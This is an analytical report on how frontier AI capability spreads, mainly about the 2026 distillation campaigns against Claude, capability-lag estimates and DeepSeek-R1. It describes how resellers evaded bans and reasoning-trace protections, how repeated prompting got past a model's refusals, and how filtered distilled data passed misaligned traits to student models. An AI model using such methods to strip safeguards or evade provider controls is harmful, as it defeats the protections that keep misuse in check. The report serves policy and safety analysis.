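# How frontier AI capability spreads through distillation, weight theft, open release and independent research

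## The four routes and the measures used to compare them

Frontier AI models are currently the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them at a cost few others can afford. These companies mostly sell access to their best models while keeping the models themselves secret, but capability still spreads by four routes. Another actor can train its own model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. It can steal the file that contains the leading model. It can download such a file if a developer has published one. It can also do the research itself, drawing on papers and newly hired staff.

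Distillation drew much of the political attention in 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and in April a White House memorandum and a House bill treated the practice as a national security threat. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recounts these events; it comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that argues for strong countermeasures. How much a restriction on distillation achieves depends on what the same actors can obtain through the other three routes.

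### How developers make a model, and what a customer sees

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it builds an answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the weights in stages.

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve those predictions. This gives the model broad knowledge of facts and patterns but does not yet make it a dependable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts hard problems, often with web search or a coding environment, and an automatic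 check rewards successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to use the same strategies again. CNAS explains that these stages improve one another, because a better fine-tuned model solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so has harder successes to learn from, and its output can be used to pre-train a successor.

Training produces a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further without the original training data or the developer's consent.

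A customer who uses the model through an API, the provider's request interface, gets far less, because the API returns only text. The weights and training data stay on the provider's machines. Many US developers also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, because a rival could train on it. Sources disagree on how well they hide it. CNAS writes that attackers can still trick US models into revealing their reasoning, and cites a Google report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to do so. In the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full hidden reasoning chains. Both accounts could be right if the attempts extracted only fragments of the reasoning.

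### What changes hands on each route

Distillation spreads capability through a model's outputs. The technique originally meant training a small "student" model to match a large "teacher" model's whole probability distribution over next tokens, which requires access to the teacher's internals. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) contrasts this "white-box" form with a "black-box" form, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written. An outsider with an API account can normally use only the black-box form. CNAS lists four uses for a teacher's outputs: creating synthetic training data, providing reasoning traces to imitate, cleaning existing datasets, and grading the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, where the student doesn't copy the teacher's answers.

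Most distillation is routine and uncontroversial. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V4 model in-house by training a separate expert for each domain and then distilling the experts into a single model. The word "distillation" in a company's technical report is therefore no sign of wrongdoing. The contested practice is unauthorised distillation, which uses access that breaks the provider's terms or evades its controls. CNAS's term, "adversarial distillation", is narrower because it covers only work done for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. It would exclude an American company that broke the same terms for its own benefit. The practice is not confined to China. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent.

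In weight theft, an intruder or employee copies a model's weights without the owner's consent. People often call distillation theft too, but Sokhansanj objects because the distiller never enters the developer's internal systems and the model remains a black box to them. The distinction matters for comparing the routes as well as for law, because a thief has the original model with all the abilities it had when copied, while a distiller has a different model trained on some of the original's answers.

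In an open release, the owner chooses to publish the same kind of file. The owner decides which model to release and when, and may attach a licence that restricts use, though users can ignore it.

On the independent research route, only ideas pass between developers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, describes several ways this happens: researchers talk, researchers change employers, and laboratories reconstruct a rival's method from public information. Sometimes just learning that something can be done leads others to put their effort into doing it. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release despite limited public detail. A follower may also invent something new, which is the only one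 of the ways of catching up Epoch considers that could take it past the frontier.

Followers combine these routes. A laboratory can do its own pre-training, borrow a published method and distil the remaining capability from a rival's model. The routes can also follow one another. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed capability from a US model, other Chinese developers can distil freely from that developer's model.

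### Five measures

This report compares how much money, computing power and staff each route requires from the follower. The price of a final training run is a poor guide to the total, because most of the computing power that AI laboratories buy goes into experiments. Epoch finds that this is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can read other laboratories' papers. Running a model also costs money, even if the follower got it for free. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran long simulated cyberattacks for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

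Speed means lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower having it. Fidelity is the share of the original capability that the follower ends up with, and it varies with the test. DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to train a series of smaller models, and Epoch set out their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
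|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score in mathematics but less than half in science. Distillation can therefore serve a follower that wants one narrow skill better than one that wants all of the model's abilities. Open release has a different fidelity problem. The copy is exact, but the released model may be weaker than the developer's best. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and began selling access to GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

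Detectability depends on who can notice and whether they notice in time to stop anything. For API traffic, CNAS distinguishes the content of prompts, the identity behind an account, the network origin of requests and behaviour over time. A developer sees all of these on its own API. If the customer buys access through Amazon's cloud instead, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. When a distillation campaign is spread over several hosts, each host sees only part of it. A provider can cut off a campaign that it recognises while it is under way, but a developer that discovers a weight theft afterwards cannot stop it, because the copy is already elsewhere. With open release, only later use remains to be detected, because the acquisition is not secret. AISI notes that people can run the copies on private systems that no one can monitor. Independent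 research may go unnoticed until the follower announces a model.

What a route carries besides capability is the least tidy of the measures, because it can include safeguards, hidden traits, the freedom to modify the model and know-how for building the next one. A provider can monitor requests, filter them with classifiers and ban users only while it controls access, so these protections do not travel with the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does travel with them, but AISI describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Sokhansanj treats it as an open question whether distillation passes safeguards on or strips them away. Hidden traits are tendencies of the original model that nobody chose to copy and that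 ordinary tests may miss. Weights give their holder the freedom to modify the model, which an API account mostly does not. They are of limited help in building the next model, since they do not come with the experience of having trained the first. Distillation has a similar weakness. Epoch, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects that followers will still need to build their own systems for large-scale reinforcement learning.

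### How far behind the followers are

Lag is usually a backward-looking measure of how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and therefore less certain.

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because ECI scores carry statistical uncertainty, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled benchmark data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. This test is generous,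 and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's central score has to be strictly higher. Kimi K2.6, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, with a range of roughly 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on central scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released, but the two models' ranges overlap almost entirely.

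The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 study had found a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap has, if anything, widened slightly. Epoch gives two reasons why the four-month estimate may be too low. The first is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The second is that leading companies do not always release their best models.

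AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber capability. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of these, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert around 20 hours. These results imply a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models that AISI tested from January to September 2025. AISI regards the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

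Other tests give different figures. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, which does not fit well with a steadily closing gap. A range of four to eight months covers these estimates, and a difference of a month or two between studies may come from the choice of tests.

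### Why a lag does not identify a route

A lag measures roughly when a follower caught up, but not how. To measure what distillation contributed, someone would have to train the same model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that outside analysts have neither the base models nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to US ones on software engineering and science than on abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if engineering skill is easier to distil, but also if Chinese companies had devoted scarce computing power to the skills that customers pay for, so it does not settle how much distillation contributed.

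Epoch offers a third account, which it calls a weak guess. It suggests that the lag has held fairly steady because the ratio of computing power between leaders and followers has too. Sokhansanj adds a comparison that casts doubt on giving distillation most of the credit. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to MiniMax or Moonshot, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest.

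The open-model figure also combines two steps. A laboratory first had to build the model, through research, distillation or both, and that took the four months. Everyone else could then download it with almost no further delay.

### Followers and their means

How easy or useful a route is depends on the follower. A large laboratory such as DeepSeek or Moonshot has skilled researchers and its own training systems, so it can use outputs and ideas as well as finished models. Its main constraint is computing power. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such a laboratory also wants to build the next model, so it values know-how, which other followers may not.

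A state can use its intelligence services and can support or direct domestic companies. CNAS describes Chinese strategy this way, and lists industrial espionage and chip acquisition alongside distillation. But a state does not have to train its own models. According to CNAS, a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a private firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek's technology.

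Small firms usually want a model that is cheap to run and easy to adapt, and they cannot pre-train one themselves. Their hardware also limits the performance they can get, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the organisation's studies, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

A criminal group may need only one skill from a model, as long as nobody monitors its use and it doesn't refuse requests. The same index lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Even a model some months old can be dangerous in such a group's hands, because defenders are slow to respond. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*,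 a critic of open release says that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week.

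## The 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude

Almost everything public about how these campaigns worked comes from the accusers. The most detailed public accounts of unauthorised distillation come from Anthropic, whose models the distillers used. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A chapter of its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses five of those seven companies as well as StepFun.

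### From access to training data

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory usually goes through a reseller, known in the trade as a "transfer station". The reseller opens thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, or uses access keys stolen from legitimate customers. It then sends its own customers' requests through these accounts and keys. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller switches to another. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

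AI laboratories are only some of the resellers' customers. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that one reseller lists the cost of bans as a normal operating expense. Ordinary coding and translation queries are mixed in with the distillation traffic and help to hide it. They also bring resellers income that does not depend on distillers.

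The simplest method, once a laboratory has access to Claude, is to ask it questions and save the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba did this through two main pools of accounts, moving its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. A laboratory can also buy other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediary apps that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges.

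Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented its answers as those of their own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and ran them through Claude afterwards. Both methods supplied questions from real users, which are hard to imitate in large numbers.

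The companies then used the collected text for the purposes that CNAS distinguishes. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and turned the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning, which Anthropic says helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Reasoning traces are more useful for this than bare answers because the student model also learns to produce the intermediate steps. Anthropic normally returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but it now says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got past this protection and recovered full traces. Sokhansanj had seen no evidence of that when he wrote, so the September disclosure, if accurate, supersedes his account on this point.

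Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean data. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June that were part of a step to clean up reasoning Zhipu had already extracted. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the coding environments behind its users' sessions and turn long conversations into neater training examples. According to the February disclosure, DeepSeek asked Claude to score answers against a rubric, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers.

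Some of the reported use was engineering work rather than distillation in the strict sense. Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments and investigate model architectures, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Both companies gained working software and research help, whether or not they trained a model on Claude's outputs.

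### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic gave no dates for the three campaigns in its February disclosure. The September figures cover periods of very different lengths, so the table also gives a daily average, which is each total divided by the number of days in its period. The period from May to July is counted as the full 92 days.

| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
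| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | n/a |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | n/a |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | n/a |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
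| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or for MiniMax's later activity. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter of 10 June to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. Most of that period falls within the three months covered by the September count, so adding the two figures would count many exchanges twice.

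The companies rank differently by daily average. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks, at more than three times Moonshot's daily rate. This weakens Sokhansanj's point that DeepSeek built strong models with few exchanges. But the point still holds for DeepSeek V4, which CAISI was already testing in April, before the July traffic.

Exchanges also vary widely. One may be a long coding session that became a training example, a quick judgement on somebody else's answer, or a customer's question that Moonshot or DeepSeek forwarded to Claude and never used again. The totals measure how heavily each company used Claude, but they are a much weaker guide to how much the company learned.

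### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The companies have said little. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reported that none of the six firms in the agencies' advisory immediately responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic had not yet named SenseTime when he spoke.

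The Chinese government has replied more fully. An embassy spokesperson told Shepard that the advisory was a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations. As reported, neither reply addresses the false accounts or the forwarding of customers' requests, which distinguish the alleged conduct from ordinary distillation.

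Some evidence comes from sources independent of Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents, and The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described training smaller Qwen models on material generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These papers show that Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and that some have done so openly. They cannot confirm a covert campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude, because they involve OpenAI's models and only thousands of examples.

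Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns through network addresses, account metadata and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Nobody outside can repeat this work without the providers' logs. Resellers also make attribution harder, because some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. Assigning those requests to the wrong company would change the companies' counts but not the total, so the evidence that very large campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence for each company's exact share.

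The agencies may have their own intelligence, but two claims in their advisory conflict with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also says that DeepSeek used the listed models to train V3 and R1, but R1 first came out in early 2025, before several of those models existed. Later updates to V3 and R1 could explain this second discrepancy, but not the one about GPT-5.

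Anthropic also has interests at stake, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. Its June letter asked Congress to close loopholes in those controls and to penalise distillers. These interests are a reason for caution about Anthropic's statements on how much the traffic helped, which involve more judgement than a count of the traffic does. They are not a reason to think that Anthropic invented the traffic.

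### What the data would have cost

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, converted the February figures into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them from MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, its leading models that winter, was $25 per million output tokens. At that price:

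- 150 billion tokens × $25 per million = $3.75 million
- 400 billion tokens × $25 per million = $10 million

These figures are an upper limit on the cost of that many tokens. They assume every token was output, although part of each exchange is the prompt, for which Anthropic charged a fifth as much. Some requests may also have gone to cheaper Claude models. The distillers probably paid less than list price, too. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and resellers who use stolen cards can undercut the official price. But the figures exclude campaigns that Anthropic missed, traffic to other providers, and the staff and computing power needed to turn raw answers into useful training data.

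Nobody has published a token estimate for Alibaba. If Lambert's assumption also held for Alibaba, its 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or $38 million to $94 million at the same price. This estimate is much less certain, because Lambert was guessing about different campaigns and outsiders don't know how long Alibaba's exchanges were. Output from Fable, Anthropic's newer and more expensive model, costs $50 per million tokens, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At that price, the total would still be below $190 million.

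CNAS puts today's training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection by Epoch AI that frontier runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. The February data comes to at most about 3% of the cost of a $300 million run. Alibaba's could reach nearly a third, a serious expense if the company paid close to the list price. The purchase doesn't replace the training run in either case, because a follower still has to pre-train a model, or obtain one, and then train it on the data. The follower saves on the experiments, expert-written examples and failed attempts that went into producing the teacher's abilities, but no public figure isolates that saving.

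The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of acquiring distilled data. They may be right, but they do not say what that data cost. At Lambert's rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have cost less than $100,000, which would add less than 2% to the $5.6 million. The cost of any data from other providers' models could be far larger or close to zero.

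Lambert points out that export controls can leave a Chinese laboratory with more funding than it can spend on chips. Buying a model's answers then amounts to renting computing power in America, without smuggling hardware or committing to a data centre. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that a team can pay for one expensive answer and then use it repeatedly in training.

### How much the student gains

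Anthropic's strongest claim about fidelity, published in September and based on its own experiments, is that distillation can produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic added that the gains can spread to subjects the collected exchanges barely cover. It gives no scores, model sizes or numbers of exchanges, so readers cannot tell whether "significant" means a student model closed a tenth of the gap to Claude or most of it.

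The volume of data was large by the standards of fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thought that expanding such a set tenfold would be very reasonable. A third of Lambert's range for the February total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or between 8 and 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS therefore overstates the difference when it concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude. Dividing the total into thirds is also artificial, because DeepSeek's actual share comes to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. That is less than R1's own set, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

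There are fewer measurements of finished student models. According to CNAS, Epoch AI made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks. This is consistent with the R1 students in the first section, which kept more of their teacher's ability in mathematics than in science. DeepSeek owned that teacher and had all of its reasoning, while a laboratory that can get Claude's reasoning only by evading controls has worse training material. The R1 results therefore probably overstate what such a laboratory would achieve with a similar student and the same effort.

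Lambert accepts that distillation helps but thinks people overrate its effect on the final model. He wrote in February that it can give a laboratory a massive boost in a skill for which it has no training pipeline of its own. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says the main benefit comes in supervised fine-tuning and mid-training, a stage in which a partly trained model continues predicting text on a smaller, better selected dataset. His example is a physics benchmark on which US laboratories are far ahead. A follower could collect some problems, get a frontier model's solutions and train its own model on them. It would then go through what he calls a long, strenuous process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning.

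Reinforcement learning limits how much a teacher model can contribute, because it adjusts the probabilities of what the student itself would write. The student therefore has to make its own attempts at each problem, which takes most of the computing power, and another model's attempts cannot simply replace them. A teacher can still grade the attempts, but Lambert says that such graders are unreliable and that nobody can afford to use Anthropic's best model at the necessary scale. He expects distillation to account for a shrinking share of a model's performance as laboratories put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

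The September disclosure suggests that Lambert may be underestimating one way a teacher model can help. Reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as attempts and grades, and each task needs an environment to work in and a way of checking the result. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to develop training environments. Lambert says that prompts with carefully designed environments are often the hardest thing to obtain. A teacher that supplies the tasks could therefore help a good deal even if it never grades an attempt, and a comparison based on fine-tuning data alone would not measure this help.

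More data from a stronger teacher does not guarantee a better student. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, and that open projects, including Olmo, have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers. Sometimes a smaller, less obvious model works better. He estimates that a good fine-tuning set contains on the order of a million prompts, so many of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were probably duplicates, experiments or data that was later filtered out.

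Officials and developers disagree along the same lines. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if it did not help. That is a fair reason to believe distillation brings some benefit, but if access was cheap, even a modest benefit would have justified the effort.

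The evidence suggests that distillation substantially improves particular skills, especially ones the follower has only begun to develop, but it does not justify treating the student model as a copy of Claude. Anthropic and Lambert may be measuring different things, since a gain that looks large just after fine-tuning can be a small part of the total gain after months of reinforcement learning.

### Spotting the traffic and proving what it produced

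A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send, and says the pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the US agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Alibaba's traffic fits this description. At its peak, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one every 100 seconds day and night. According to Exame, the accounts also shared a fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to connect them.

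A developer can recognise a campaign and still fail to stop it in time. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start collecting data from a new model almost as soon as it is available, although using the data takes much longer. Alibaba's campaign went on for months and continued after its first pool of accounts was banned.

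Purchased transcripts are harder still to detect. The people whose conversations SenseTime bought were using Claude for their own purposes, so there was no reason for their requests to look like distillation. The provider may notice the reseller, but the logs are sold elsewhere and the buyer never sends a request. A company may therefore have outputs from a provider's model even if the provider sees no distillation traffic from it.

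Showing that a finished model learned from Claude is a separate problem. The best-known clue is that some Chinese models, when asked, claim to be Claude. Lambert attributes this to next-token training, in which a student model learns clusters of words that recur in the teacher's text, including the teacher's name. He considers it a sign of training on Claude's reasoning. But it is weak evidence of unauthorised access, because text written by Claude is all over the internet, and a laboratory may have distilled a third company's model that already made the same claim. A model trained on Claude also may not claim to be Claude, because its developer can delete the name from the training data or train the model to give a different one.

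A provider can build a better test if it watermarks its text in advance, using a secret key to make some word choices slightly more likely than others. Readers do not notice the difference, but a student trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the same pattern, and whoever has the key can test for it statistically. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports that, with access to the student's weights, such a test detected training on watermarked text with high confidence even when that text made up only 5% of the training data. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which would make the test easier. Rewriting or heavily filtering the answers weakens the signal, and the method cannot detect training on text that the provider never watermarked.

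Even a positive result would show only that the student had trained on the teacher's outputs, not how the developer got them or how much of the student's ability came from them. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the critical core of Chinese companies' AI development, a causal claim they infer from the scale and sophistication of the traffic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies say Fable 5 data helped to train it, but Lambert thinks the timing makes the data unlikely to have mattered.

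### Safeguards, habits and hidden traits

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not pass to a distilled model. This is clearly true of classifiers and account bans, which stay with the provider. Refusals can pass, because a student model trained on enough of them can learn to refuse. But a laboratory collecting successful coding sessions has little reason to keep refusals in its training data, so how cautious the student is depends mainly on the safeguards its own developer adds.

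More worryingly, Anthropic says that in its experiments, a student distilled from a frontier model could help with harmful biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student has learned to reason better in general, since better reasoning helps with nearly every task. If the result holds, removing sensitive topics from Claude's answers would not make them safe to distil. Anthropic has published no figures for this result either.

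Developers can also use a teacher model to give a student model habits that the teacher lacks. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The evidence on hidden traits comes from controlled experiments. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the required format and trained a student model on the rest. The data never mentioned owls, yet the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. When the teacher was misaligned and gave malicious or dangerous answers, a student trained on its filtered number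 sequences began to give such answers too.

The effect has a condition that matters a great deal here: the teacher and the student must start from the same base model, or from very similar ones. A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument shows why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes in the weights. If both models started from the same weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small step of training the student to match them, with squared error as the measure, changes the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's original change is

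*d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²*

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at worst not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two started from different weights, *d* has no corresponding meaning in the student, and the argument fails. In the experiments, too, the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different bases.

Claude and Qwen are built on different base models, each trained by its own company, so there is little reason to expect hidden traits to pass between them. Traits visible in the text, such as Claude's style or name, can pass between any two models by ordinary imitation. Hidden traits are a greater concern when a developer distils one version of its own model into another, or when an outsider uses a released model to train another copy of the same base model.

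The campaigns also exposed Chinese companies' user data to Anthropic, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to Claude. By Anthropic's account, the material included working credentials for a Russian government database and camera footage that a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing to track one person.

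## DeepSeek-R1 and the independent re-creation of reasoning models

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-documented case of a follower re-creating a frontier capability through its own research. OpenAI had announced the first such model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74.4% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 9.3%. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam.

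OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent thinking about each problem. It also published o1-preview's full reasoning on several problems, so readers could see the model correct its mistakes and abandon approaches that failed. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rules for rewarding answers. Users saw a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI's reasons for showing only a summary included "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable.

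### What the announcement gave away

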